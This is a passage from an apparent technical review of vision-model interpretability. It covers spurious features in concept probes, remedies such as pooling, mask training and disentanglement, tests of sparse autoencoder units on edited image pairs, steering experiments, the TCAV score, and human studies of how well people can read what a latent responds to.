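Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also looked for spurious features by eye, using heatmaps of the contributions φ laid over the photographs. For "car", the standard probe's evidence was often on wheels and the road beneath them. For "building", much of it was in the upper corners of the picture, whether or not the building reached that far. They suspect that the probe used sky as a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors. To explain why only the corners mattered and not the whole sky, they suggest that convolutional networks pad the edges of each grid, which lets later layers detect where in the picture something is. Pooling made the corner cue much less common.

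Another test used an optimiser to change a random image until its activations pointed along a probe's direction. Images made with the standard probes showed boats with water and horses with grass or hay, while those made with the mask-trained probes showed less of these surroundings.

The images that best fit a direction were less useful. For each object, the researchers ranked 100 test photographs that contained it, and the top ones for "car" showed streets with cars, roads and buildings. Since all 100 contained a car, the ranking doesn't show whether the car or the road gave a photograph its high rank. The corner cue is even harder to spot this way, because many photographs of buildings have sky at the top. A heatmap shows the location, but it can't separate properties that occupy the same pixels, such as a horse and the brown of its coat.

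### Changing how the probe learns

A standard probe has a separate weight for every channel at every position, so it has to learn to detect a hoof on the left and a hoof on the right separately. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) showed in *Explaining Explainability* that this can change what a direction stands for. When they trained a CAV on pictures with stripes only on the left, it became a CAV for "stripes on the left".

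Pooling prevents this by requiring v(c, p) = α(c) for every position p. The probe's score becomes Σ α(c)·s(c) plus the offset, where s(c) is the sum of channel c over the whole picture, and the number of weights drops from 100,352 to 2,048. In the table, both ordinary and hard accuracy rose by about 2 points. Pooling is easy to apply, but the improvement is limited because the probe can still use grass, which gets the same weight wherever it is.

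Training on masks adjusts the weights so that φ(p) is high where the object is and low everywhere else, which makes the grass beside a horse a negative example within the same photograph. This gave the highest hard accuracy, but it requires outlines of the object, and the probes tended to respond to textures. For "car", they responded to shiny metal, while the standard probe responded more to wheels. Averaging the standard and mask-trained directions seems the best compromise in the table. With pooling, it matched the highest ordinary accuracy and raised hard accuracy from 0.571 to 0.586.

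*ConEx* (2026) applies a similar idea to the difference of means. It averages the activations of regions that show the concept and subtracts the average for regions that show other concepts. If the concept is "horse" and the others include "grass", the subtracted average includes activations from grass regions, so grass counts as evidence against "horse".

Another option is to add hard negatives, which for "horse" would include empty pastures. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest this for future work. Kumar and colleagues' lemma gives a reason to expect it to help, since with enough empty pastures near the boundary, the probe would no longer benefit from using grass. The standard probe's false positives are a convenient source of hard negatives, once any unlabelled horses are removed.

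The choice of negatives also affects what the probe learns. If the negatives for a horse probe are all empty pastures, the probe can separate the two sets by detecting any large animal, so the set needs cows too. Nicolson and colleagues found that probes for medical features in skin photographs were only 50–65% accurate when the negatives were random images, and 60–75% accurate when they were images that experts had marked as lacking the feature.

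### Why averages keep the grass

The difference of means had the lowest hard accuracy in the table. Yet Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, recommend it as a more precise way to find a concept's direction. An example with three neurons shows how both results can be right. Let h be 1 if there is a horse and g be 1 if there is grass, and let l be the brightness of the light, which varies independently of both:

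- neuron 1 has the value h + l;
- neuron 2 has the value l;
- neuron 3 has the value g.

Adding a horse to the picture changes the activations by (1, 0, 0), so this is the horse direction. The best detector has weights (1, −1, 0), because subtracting neuron 2 cancels the light and leaves exactly h. A good probe can therefore point 45 degrees away from the horse direction.

The difference of means also cancels the light, because the light is the same on average with and without horses. It doesn't cancel the grass, because 90% of the horse photographs in the earlier collection had grass and 10% of the others did. The difference of means is therefore (1, 0, 0.8).

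Pahde and colleagues tested the difference of means on properties they could add themselves, such as time stamps on photographs of skin, and used the resulting change in activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference of means was closer to this direction than a standard probe, although the probe was better at separating the images. Another of their tests used generated images of birds in which a single part defined each class and the other parts were random, so the other parts were unlikely to appear consistently with the defining part, as grass does with horses.

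More photographs of the same kind don't solve the problem. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one on the beach barely changes the average, so it barely changes the difference of means. A standard probe can move its boundary to classify that one horse correctly. In experiments by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, standard and mask-trained probes became more accurate as the training set grew from 10 to 250 images of each kind, but the difference of means did not.

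A better solution is to compare images that are alike except for the property. Delzer and Bender (2026), who study unwanted cues such as watermarks in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the images with and without the cue should come from the same class. Otherwise, the direction will mix the cue with features of the class. For horses, this means subtracting the average for empty pastures from the average for horses on pastures, which gives (1, 0, 0) in the example. Finding enough empty pastures is difficult, since the earlier collection has only five photographs of grass without a horse.

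### Separating tangled directions

An analyst can also try to remove the grass after training. If v is the probe's direction and u is a direction for the unwanted feature, both of length 1, then

v′ = v − (u·v)u

is at right angles to u. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did this with the false-positive direction as u, and the generated pictures for "car" then contained much less road and vegetation. But if the false positives for "horse" include cows, this subtraction also removes part of what horses and cows share. At the average similarity of 0.62, it removes 38% of the direction's squared length.

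Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjust many directions at once. They worked with photographs of celebrities, where "beard" and "necktie" often occur together because both are common among men. Their training adds a penalty

α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

where the rows of C are the concept directions, scaled to length 1, and I is the identity matrix. The entries of CCᵀ are the cosine similarities, so the penalty is zero when all the directions are at right angles. With a moderate α, the directions became nearly perpendicular and still separated the labelled images about as well on average, although "young" got worse and "pale skin" got better. With a very large α, they stopped separating the images well.

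The new directions were also more useful for editing. In a model that generates faces, moving along the original "necktie" direction also added moustaches and glasses, while the adjusted direction added a necktie and changed these other features much less. In another test, the researchers put a time stamp on 40% of the photographs of blonde people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier would learn to use it. They often also added a white box to the stamped photographs. Subtracting the original time-stamp direction from the activations helped a little on stamped photographs but reduced accuracy on clean ones. Subtracting the adjusted direction worked well on both.

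However, perpendicular directions don't guarantee that each one matches its human-defined concept. Most pairs of random directions in a space this large are almost perpendicular. Directions for related concepts perhaps ought to overlap, as with a beard and a moustache, which are both facial hair. The penalty also covers only the concepts on the list, so the "horse" direction can still partly encode grass if nobody labels grass.

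*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a way to find companions that nobody has thought of. The method splits a classifier's activations into unnamed parts and computes how those parts would have to change to correct each mistake. If the classifier relies on pasture to recognize horses, correcting a missed horse tends to increase the pasture part, and correcting a false alarm tends to decrease it. Parts that represent the horse itself show much less of this asymmetry. The method needs class labels but no labels for pasture.

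If two properties always occur together in the training pictures, the network itself may not separate them, because doing so would not improve its performance in training. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on generated pictures of coloured shapes. When every combination of colour and shape was equally common, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the CAVs became slightly similar, and when red and triangle always occurred together, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same property.

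Even the slight similarity distorted the results of the influence test that Kim and colleagues introduced. The test gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is irrelevant to that class and the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set.

If the network has never separated two properties, retraining may be the only remedy. *Noise or Signal* (2020) trained a network on objects with random backgrounds. It scored 22.3 points higher than a network trained on ordinary photographs when the backgrounds pointed to the wrong class, but it was less accurate on the original photographs.

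### Properties with no location

A colour cast is a tint over the whole photograph, so most of these tests don't suit it. Replacing the background would remove most of the tint. The mask would cover the entire picture, so any probe with some positive evidence would get a segmentation score of 1. Delzer and Bender add that heatmaps are hard to read when several such properties overlap, such as a colour cast and a background texture. A suitable test keeps the tint and changes the scene. Testing robustness to flipping still makes sense, but turning the picture grey would remove the colour cast.

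All the remedies except training on masks are possible for a tint. Pooling fits well, because a tint is the same property everywhere in the picture. If most orange-tinted photographs in a collection are sunsets, then sunsets with neutral colours correspond to the empty pastures, and orange-tinted kitchens correspond to the horses on beaches. With both kinds in the right proportions, the difference of means is also suitable. Subtracting a "sunset" direction could work too, if it was trained on sunsets with and without the tint.

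Pahde and colleagues studied a property of this kind by brightening some of the hand X-rays from one age group, so that networks learned to use brightness when estimating age. They then retrained the networks with a penalty for relying on the brightness direction and tested them on X-rays that were all brightened. When the direction was computed as a difference of means, one network's accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.61, while directions from standard probes gave at most 0.50. In another network, the difference of means raised accuracy from 0.48 to 0.67, but logistic regression raised it to 0.74, possibly because other useful signals were correlated with brightness in that network.

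## Changing one thing at a time, in the image or in the latent space

Pahde and colleagues brightened the X-rays themselves, so they knew how the altered images differed from the rest. Researchers call a deliberate change like this an intervention, and it can rule out explanations that a correlation leaves open. If a researcher removes only the horse from a photograph of a horse in a pasture, the grass stays the same, so a change in the latent can't be a response to grass.

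Two edits to one such photograph would be enough to distinguish the four candidate properties discussed earlier. The table shows how a latent that follows each candidate would respond.

| Edit | Horse | Pasture | Horse or pasture | Horse and pasture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the horse, keep the pasture | switches off | stays on | stays on | switches off |
| Remove the pasture, keep the horse | stays on | switches off | stays on | switches off |

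Real edits are rarely this clean, so a lot depends on checking what else they changed.

Researchers can also change a latent's value inside the network and observe the effect on the network's output or, in an image generator, on the picture. This shows how the latent affects the output, which can differ from the visual property it responds to. For example, a latent that responds to grass can raise the score for "horse".

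### Matching several units to one attribute

Klotz and colleagues built what they believe is the first test of how SAE units respond to edits of realistic images. They first had to decide which units to watch for each property. A single unit is often not enough, because of feature splitting, where several units each cover part of one human property. They therefore match each labelled attribute to a small group of units:

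1. Count a unit as active on an image if its value is above zero.
2. Pick the unit whose active images agree best with the images that have the attribute.
3. Set aside the images with the attribute that this unit covers, and pick the unit that agrees best with the rest.
4. Stop after three units, or earlier if another unit would not improve the group's F1. The group counts as active when any of its units is active.

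To measure agreement in steps 2 and 3, they recommend a variant of F1 that favours precision, which here means the share of a unit's active images that have the attribute:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Suppose a collection contains six brown horses, four white horses and some cows. Unit A is active on all ten horses and five cows, unit B on the brown horses only, and unit C on the white horses only. A has the highest F1 of any single unit, 0.80 against 0.75 for B, but once A is in the group, adding other units cannot remove its five cows. B has a higher F₀.₅ than A, 0.88 against 0.71. Adding C to B then covers the remaining horses and gives the group a perfect F1.

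Setting aside the covered images makes a large difference. For one SAE with 2,048 units, the ten units that individually agreed best with each attribute had a gain of 0.16 as a group over an untrained SAE, compared with 0.40 for groups chosen step by step.

The method suits properties that split into separate cases, such as brown horses and white horses, but it suits the paper's own example less well. Klotz and colleagues suggest that an SAE might split "striped belly" into a unit for stripes and a unit for the belly region. A group that is active whenever either unit is active would also respond to striped wings and plain bellies, so recombining the units would require both to be active at once.

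### Pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute

Klotz and colleagues made their pairs with Flux2, a program that edits images according to written instructions. They built two sets.

The first, synCUB, starts from bird photographs with detailed labels for the colour, shape and pattern of each body part. Flux2 received a photograph to edit and a reference picture of another bird with the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast. It was instructed to change only that attribute and keep the bird's identity, pose and background. The final set has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes.

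The other set, synCOCO, starts from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. Flux2 only removed objects from these scenes, because adding them would often produce absurd results, such as a car where a table had been. If a scene contained several kinds of object, the researchers chose the kind with the fewest instances and broke ties by choosing the kind that filled the largest area. This set has 2,534 pairs.

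synCOCO only removes labelled objects, so it covers only the first row of the table above. Removing a horse exposes a latent that responds to grass, because that latent stays active. But a latent that responds to "horse and pasture" would switch off, just as a horse latent should. No pair in the set removes the pasture and keeps the horse, because grass is not one of COCO's 80 object categories.

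### A score for the response to an edit

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched units switch on and off as they should. Suppose an edit turns a plain belly into a striped one. Let z be 1 if any unit matched to "striped belly" is active in the original picture and 0 if not, and let ẑ be the same for the edited picture. The response to the added attribute is

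δ_add = ẑ − z

and δ_rem is the same difference for the units matched to "plain belly", the attribute that the edit removed. If Δ_add and Δ_rem are the averages over all pairs, then

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

The score reaches its maximum of 2 when every edit switches the added attribute on and the removed one off. Edits in synCOCO only remove objects, so Δ_add is set to 0 and the maximum is 1.

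Here is a small case with four pairs.

| Pair | "Striped" units, before → after | "Plain" units, before → after | δ_add | δ_rem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 | −1 |

The averages are 0.5 and −0.75, so the score is 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. In the fourth pair, the "striped" units add nothing to the score because they were already active before the edit, perhaps in response to ripples on the water behind the bird.

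Counting units only as on or off makes the score strict about units that combine several concepts. The earlier latent that adds 1 for a horse and 1 for grass would drop from 2 to 1 when the horse disappears, but its response would be zero because it would still count as active. The rule also misses real responses, since a unit that falls from 5 to 0.1 counts as unchanged. Klotz and colleagues chose it deliberately because, in their view, a unit whose strength encodes several things isn't properly separated.

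A unit could also score well by switching on or off whenever anything in the image changes. The researchers therefore measured how often units matched to unedited attributes switched. The average was 12% on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. The second rate is high for edits meant to change only one attribute, though the researchers call both low. Some of these switches may be correct responses to unintended changes by Flux2.

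### Better matches, weaker responses

Klotz and colleagues trained four types of SAE on the whole-picture vectors of CLIP and DINOv2, in six sizes from 128 to 4,096 units. As a check, they ran the same procedure on an SAE with random weights and on random activations. The TAPAScore fell to nearly zero in both cases. The match with labels also fell clearly, but an untrained SAE still matched some attributes by chance, and larger ones matched more. Chance matches raise the TAPAScore much less, because the researchers chose the units on the original photographs and tested them on the edited pairs. Three measures from earlier work were worse at separating trained SAEs from untrained ones. One hardly separated them, another failed to do so on the bird photographs, and the third gave the untrained SAE a higher score.

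The two scores diverged most for TopK SAEs, which keep only the largest values for each picture (32 in these experiments). With CLIP on the bird photographs, larger TopK SAEs matched the labels better up to 2,048 units, even after subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. But their response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. The fall was less steep with DINOv2.

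The weaker response has at least two possible explanations. A larger SAE gives the search more units to choose from, so more of the matches may depend on quirks of the labelled photographs. Its units may also be more specialised, so a slightly unnatural edit could push one out of the top 32 even though the attribute is still there. Testing the matched units on new, unedited photographs would help separate these explanations, because a specialised unit should still do well on those.

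Klotz and colleagues also compared the two scores across all combinations of SAE type and size. On synCUB, SAEs that matched the labels better also responded better to edits. On synCOCO, the correlation was close to zero for groups of units and negative for single units. These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the best-matched unit within one SAE is likely to respond. But they do show that a match score is a poor guide to choosing an SAE. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

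A unit can match a label without tracking the property the label names. In one example, the top four images for the unit that best matched "sports ball" all showed tennis, and one had no visible ball. Removing the ball from an image of a tennis court should switch off a unit that detects balls but not one that detects tennis.

Edits can also reveal which part of a picture a unit depends on. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, note that a vision transformer mixes information from the whole image, so the patch where a unit is active may not be what activates it. They traced each activation back to the patches that influenced it most, then checked the result by inserting patches. The traced patches restored or suppressed the activation more effectively than the patches where the unit was most active. One unit that seemed to respond to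 open mouths also depended on eyes and a nose.

### Edits that change more than intended

Image-editing models learn from photographs, so they also learn which things usually appear together. A model that removes a horse has to fill in the background, and might also remove the rider, the saddle or the fence. A model that adds stripes to a belly might also add them to the wings. In either case, a latent that tracks the unintended change would respond to the edit and be mistaken for one that tracks the intended property.

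To screen their pairs, Klotz and colleagues trained a classifier on the original photographs in each collection and flagged a pair if the classifier got the edited attribute wrong in either picture. This flagged 54% of the synCUB pairs and 72% of the synCOCO pairs. Four of the researchers then reviewed flagged pairs by eye. For synCOCO, they also reviewed all 2,504 unflagged pairs and rejected 903, mostly because part of the object was still visible.

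In synCUB, reviewers checked only the flagged pairs and removed 130. To test the screening, the researchers mixed 150 flagged pairs with 150 unflagged ones and reviewed them without knowing which were flagged. They rejected 21% of the flagged pairs and 11% of the unflagged ones, so roughly one in ten unchecked pairs is probably faulty. The original review had removed only about 8% of the flagged pairs, which suggests that the reviewers' standards varied.

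They also seem to have kept synCUB pairs in which the edit changed other attributes too, as long as the intended change was present and the picture looked valid. This weakens the claim that the pairs differ in exactly one attribute. If striped bellies often came with striped wings, the TAPAScore for "striped belly" would partly measure the response to striped wings. Faulty pairs can also lower the score, for example when the intended change is too faint to see, so the net effect is hard to predict.

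Editing can also alter a picture in ways that people don't notice. The screening classifiers were less accurate on the edited pictures, with F1 falling from 0.58 to 0.42 for birds and from 0.63 to 0.42 for everyday scenes. An easy control would be to have the editor redraw each picture without changing any attribute. If a latent responds as strongly to this redrawing as to the removal of a horse, it is probably responding to side effects of the editing.

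### Moving along directions in an image generator

Image generators allow the opposite experiment, in which researchers change a latent and see how the picture changes. A random direction changes many things at once, so researchers need a way to choose which directions to try. Voynov and Babenko trained directions that a second network could tell apart, but people often found them hard to interpret. LatentCLR, which Yüksel and colleagues published in 2021, trains each direction to have a similar effect on the generator's internal features whatever the starting picture, and a different effect from the other directions. A direction can be consistent in this way and still change more than one visual property, for example by always adding both snow and a dark sky.

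Schwettmann and colleagues optimised their directions to change as little as possible. If G_ℓ(z) is what the generator has computed from the starting vector z by layer ℓ, they look for the direction d of length 1 that minimises

‖G_ℓ(z + d) − G_ℓ(z)‖²

Early layers mostly control the layout of a scene and late layers the fine detail, so holding one layer nearly still restricts the kind of change a direction can make. To get a varied set, the researchers started from the last layer and required each new direction to be at right angles to those already found for later layers. They computed 20 directions for each of 64 starting vectors and applied each direction to a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and an outdoor market. This gave the 5,120 pairs of pictures that the crowd workers described.

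The descriptions contained 2,800 different terms, of which 1,372 occurred more than once. For the regression that gave each word its own direction, the researchers made a table W with a row for each description and a column for each word, with a 1 wherever the description used the word. If the rows of D are the directions that people described, the word directions are the rows of the matrix E that minimises

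‖WE − D‖² + λ‖E‖²

where the second term keeps the word directions short. The direction for "snow" is then roughly what the snow descriptions have in common once the other words have accounted for their share. If "snow" and "dark" always occurred together, though, the two words would get exactly the same direction. Free descriptions therefore don't escape the problem of properties that appear together.

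To test the word directions, Schwettmann and colleagues showed people a new picture and four altered versions. One version was made by moving the picture along the direction for a given word, and the others by moving it along directions for other words. People picked the version that fitted the word, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For the most frequent words, they were right 79% of the time for attributes (mostly colour or light), 64% for objects, and 47% for geometry, such as "angle" or "larger". Accuracy for individual words ranged from 100% for "green" in the cottages to 13% for "table" in the kitchens.

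Directions learned from one kind of scene transferred poorly to others. Across all words, accuracy fell from 66% to 39%, better than guessing but short of the majority mentioned in the paper's text. Some of these cases were nearly impossible, such as adding kitchen appliances to a lake.

Choosing among four pictures is also an easy test to pass. If the "snow" direction darkens the sky and strips the leaves from the trees as well, it is still the best fit for "snow". The results show that many directions add the right thing, but they provide little evidence about whether the directions leave everything else unchanged. Voynov and Babenko's assessors judged whether a direction changed a single thing, which is closer to what a match requires.

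Researchers soon automated the naming. In *CLIP2StyleGAN*, Femiani, Mitra and colleagues (2021) applied principal component analysis to CLIP's embeddings of 70,000 photographs of faces. For each resulting direction, they collected the 100 photographs furthest along it and searched for the words whose CLIP embeddings fitted them best. If the words were unrelated, such as one for age and one for facial expression, they split the direction and then transferred the parts to a face generator. This saves the crowd workers' time, but both the direction and its name come from CLIP, so if CLIP's embeddings mix up a property with another that often appears alongside it, the name will contain the same mistake.

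### Steering with sparse autoencoder units

More recent work moves single SAE units, which researchers call steering. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, describe how to do this without disturbing the rest of the activations. An SAE never rebuilds an activation vector a perfectly, so they first record the error e = a − â. They then change one unit from z to z′, decode the result and add the error back. Everything else cancels, which leaves

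a′ = a + (z′ − z)d

where d is the unit's direction in the decoder. The later layers then continue from a′ instead of a.

In their main example, they found a CLIP unit that was active on blue feathers and turned it down in a photograph of a blue jay. The predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another example, they turned down a "sand" unit in DINOv2 while a classifier labelled each part of a beach scene. The labels for the sandy parts changed to "earth, ground" and "water", and the other labels stayed nearly the same.

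Stevens and colleagues take these results as strong evidence for the units' names. The beach example is more convincing because the effect stayed where the sand was. In the bird example, a unit for "blue jay" could have had the same effect as a unit for blue feathers, since the nutcracker is related to the jay and is a natural second prediction. Turning the unit down on other blue birds would help distinguish these explanations. The paper presents these cases as individual examples and doesn't report how often such edits work.

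Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, counted how many units could steer CLIP's output. They raised each unit's activation to 150, above which nothing more changed, and recorded how this shifted CLIP's probabilities over a list of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is based on the squares of these changes. If all the probability ends up shared equally among n words, the score is about 1/n. Of 12,000 units from one SAE, 1,322 scored above 0.1, and about 100 each moved all the probability to a single word.

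A high score means the effect is concentrated on a few words, but those words may be unrelated to the images that activate the unit, or even to each other. As Joseph and colleagues note, a unit that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promotes two related words. Turning a unit up this far may also produce activations that no photograph would.

They also tried switching off units that stood for unwanted cues. For blond hair in photographs of celebrities, they switched off units whose average activation was higher on blond people than on others, and CLIP's worst-group accuracy at recognising gender rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. For the backgrounds in *Waterbirds*, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 24.6%. For misleading words written on a picture, they compared each picture with a copy that had a word added, and switched off 495 units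 that responded to the difference. Accuracy rose from 54% to 79% on one benchmark and by 4 to 6 points on two others. Choosing units from matched pairs may have helped, since the added word was the only difference within each pair, but the three tasks are too different to be sure.

Steering also works in image generators, but some of these experiments reveal little about visual latents. The SAE in *Concept Steerers* (2025) decomposes the representation of the written prompt, so its units correspond to wording rather than to anything in a picture. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also steers a diffusion model, tests SAEs on vision encoders, and takes the results as evidence that the units are meaningful.

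In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steer units that an SAE finds in the image-generating part of a diffusion model. To find a unit for "red dress", they average the SigLIP 2 embeddings of the 64 image patches that activate each unit most, then pick the unit whose average is closest to the embedding of the phrase. Because this often finds a unit for dresses in general, they also try subtracting the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" before searching. They then generate the picture again from the same prompt and random noise, adding the unit's decoder direction only within the outline of the dress.

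They tested this on 100 target concepts, each in ten contexts, and measured how much closer the edited region came to the target phrase. The best SAEs achieved 78% to 86% as much improvement as a direction computed by comparing the original with a picture made from the target prompt. Subtracting the general word increased the improvement for all 15 SAEs in all three generators. However, they used SigLIP 2 to choose the unit, measure the improvement and pick which steering strength to report for each case. Picking the best of several strengths will make even an irrelevant direction look somewhat useful. The main results don't include a randomly chosen unit for comparison, which would show how much of the improvement comes from picking the best strength.

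Subtracting the general word didn't consistently reduce changes outside the dress. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because they choose a unit by what activates it, while its side effects depend on what its decoder direction adds. They cite a 2025 study of language models in which Arad and colleagues distinguish units that respond to a concept from units that produce it.

In the earlier example with three neurons, the best direction for detecting a horse differs from the direction that adds one cleanly. Neuron 1 had the value h + l (horse plus light) and neuron 2 had the value l, so the best detector subtracted neuron 2 from neuron 1. Steering along that detector's weights, (1, −1, 0), has the same effect as raising h by 2 and lowering l by 1, which adds horse but also darkens the scene. A perfect detector can therefore fail a steering test. Steering along (1, 0, 0) adds horse without changing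 the light, but those weights make a poor detector because they also respond to light.

### What the TCAV score measures

Kim and colleagues' influence test, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), also moves a latent, but only by an infinitesimal amount. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images on which the slope ∇h(a)·v is positive, meaning that a tiny step along the CAV v would raise the class score h. Stevens and colleagues object that the test only reveals correlations. That objection doesn't seem to apply to the slope, which measures how the output responds to a change in the activations. The direction's name does rest on correlation, as do the names of many SAE units used for steering.

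Kim and colleagues tested the TCAV score on networks where they could roughly tell what each one relied on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. In some training sets the caption always named the right class, and in others it was often a random word. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. The networks could still recognise cabs, so they were using the image, and in every network the TCAV score for the cab image was higher than for the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image both rose as the training captions became less reliable. This is good evidence that the score tracks what a network uses when each concept direction represents only its intended concept. The caption direction probably did, because the researchers had trained it on captions surrounded by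 scrambled pixels.

The score counts only whether each slope is positive, so negligible slopes count as much as steep ones. A slope also misses effects that appear only after a larger step. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) therefore shifts the activations by a definite amount and compares the outputs.

The result also depends on chance. *α-TCAV* (2026) traces the variation to two sources, the class images and the CAV, which changes with the photographs used to train it. The usual remedy, described in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), is to average the score over many CAVs before comparing it with 0.5. With 500 CAVs, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5.

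None of this helps if the direction mixes two properties, because the slope along it mixes their effects. Suppose a horse direction and a grass direction are at right angles, and a CAV trained on horses in pastures lies halfway between them. The slope along the CAV is then 0.71 times the sum of the slopes along the horse and grass directions. The table shows the result for two classes, assuming the slopes are the same on every image.

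| Class | Slope for horse | Slope for grass | Slope along the "horse" CAV | TCAV score for "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Carousel | 1 | −2 | −0.71 | 0 |

In this example, horses have no effect on how the network recognises golf balls, but the TCAV score suggests that they matter in every image. Horses are evidence for the carousel class in this network, but the score suggests that they count against it. More generally, Nicolson and colleagues point out that when a CAV encodes two concepts, anyone testing one unknowingly includes the effect of the other.

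A direction can also hide a real influence even when it contains no other property. Pahde and colleagues tested networks on a cue whose true direction they knew. Difference-of-means directions gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in two of the networks, while standard probes gave scores closer to 0.5, which understated how much the networks relied on the cue. A step along a probe's weights can also change other things, like the light in the three-neuron example.

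To test whether a network uses horses to recognise carousels, an analyst can remove the horses from a picture and measure the change in the class score, without using a CAV. To test whether the effect passes through a particular latent, the analyst can make the same edit but hold that latent at its original value. If the class score falls by 4 points after the edit, but by only 1 when the latent is held fixed, most of the effect in that picture passes through the latent. The latent may still respond to things other than horses.

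## Asking people, or models in their place, what a latent shows

To test a latent with edited pictures, a researcher must first pick a property to edit. In many studies, researchers instead leave the property open. They show participants pictures that activate the latent and check whether the participants can work out what it responds to.

### Four tasks for human observers

In the intruder task, a participant sees several images that belong to one latent and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) used the task to test ACE, a method that cuts the photographs of a class into pieces and groups the pieces by their activations. With six images per question, 30 participants found the intruder 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% of the time for concepts labelled by hand, compared with 17% for guessing.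 *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test with five images per question, in which 30 participants were right 88% of the time.

Participants can easily score high when the intruder differs from the rest in many ways. If five pictures show horses on pasture and the sixth shows a fire engine, participants can identify the intruder by the animal, the grass or the colour. ACE also discards the pieces that fit their group worst before anyone sees them.

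In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used a forced-choice task in which participants predicted which of two new photographs strongly activates a unit. Participants first saw reference images, some that activate the unit very strongly and some that barely activate it. They were right 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs, and 82% when an optimiser had generated them. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. Participants who knew how such networks work did no better than the others.

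The new photographs in that study came from the extremes of each unit's range, which made the task as easy as possible. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the experiment to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 130,000 responses. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and newer or larger networks were no easier to understand than one from 2014. But accuracy fell sharply when the new photographs were less extreme, so people who can tell a unit's top images from its bottom ones can't necessarily predict how it responds to images in between.

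Participants can also name the latent in their own words. In a study by Ghorbani and colleagues, participants described each of ACE's groups with one word, and on average 56% of them chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 of the 30 wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Both answers fit pictures of faces, but they are different properties, and a photograph of someone seen from behind would distinguish them because it shows a person but no face.

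In the newer pointing task, a participant sees pictures with heatmaps that mark where the latent is active, then clicks where they expect it to be active in a new picture. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used this task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the most thorough recent study of this kind.

### Right answers by elimination

Colin and colleagues turned to pointing because participants in the forced-choice task can rule out a photograph without knowing what the unit responds to. If the images that barely activate the unit show corn, for example, participants can reject a new photograph that also shows corn.

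To measure how much this helps, they ran the task with uninformative references. They kept the images that barely activate the unit, but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, around number 25,000 of 50,000. Anyone relying on what activates the unit should then be right half the time. Participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, over 2,480 trials, and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, over 1,840 trials.

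These baselines reverse the order of an earlier comparison. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 seemed slightly easier to understand. But ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its own baseline, and ViT-B/32 scored about 26 above its own.

The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. Subtracting the baseline treats every point as equally hard to gain, but ResNet-50 had only 40 points left to gain and ViT-B/32 had 46. As a share of the points left, the gains are 0.58 and 0.57, which are nearly equal. With either correction, the original three-point lead is no evidence that ResNet-50's units are easier to understand.

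### Pointing and naming in six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues then compared six vision transformers, using SAE units from a late layer of each model as the latents. Two of the models, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from photographs with class labels. The other four were general-purpose foundation models, which train on large collections without class labels. CLIP and SigLIP learn from images and their captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone.

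To get comparable latents, the researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad classes and picked the three units in each model that contributed most to classifying it. For each unit, participants saw an artificial image that activates it and nine photographs that activate it strongly, with their heatmaps. The researchers didn't name the unit, and they warned participants that it might not respond to the main object. Some participants clicked on a new photograph, while others wrote a short description of the unit and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After attention checks, 377 people and 13,400 responses remained.

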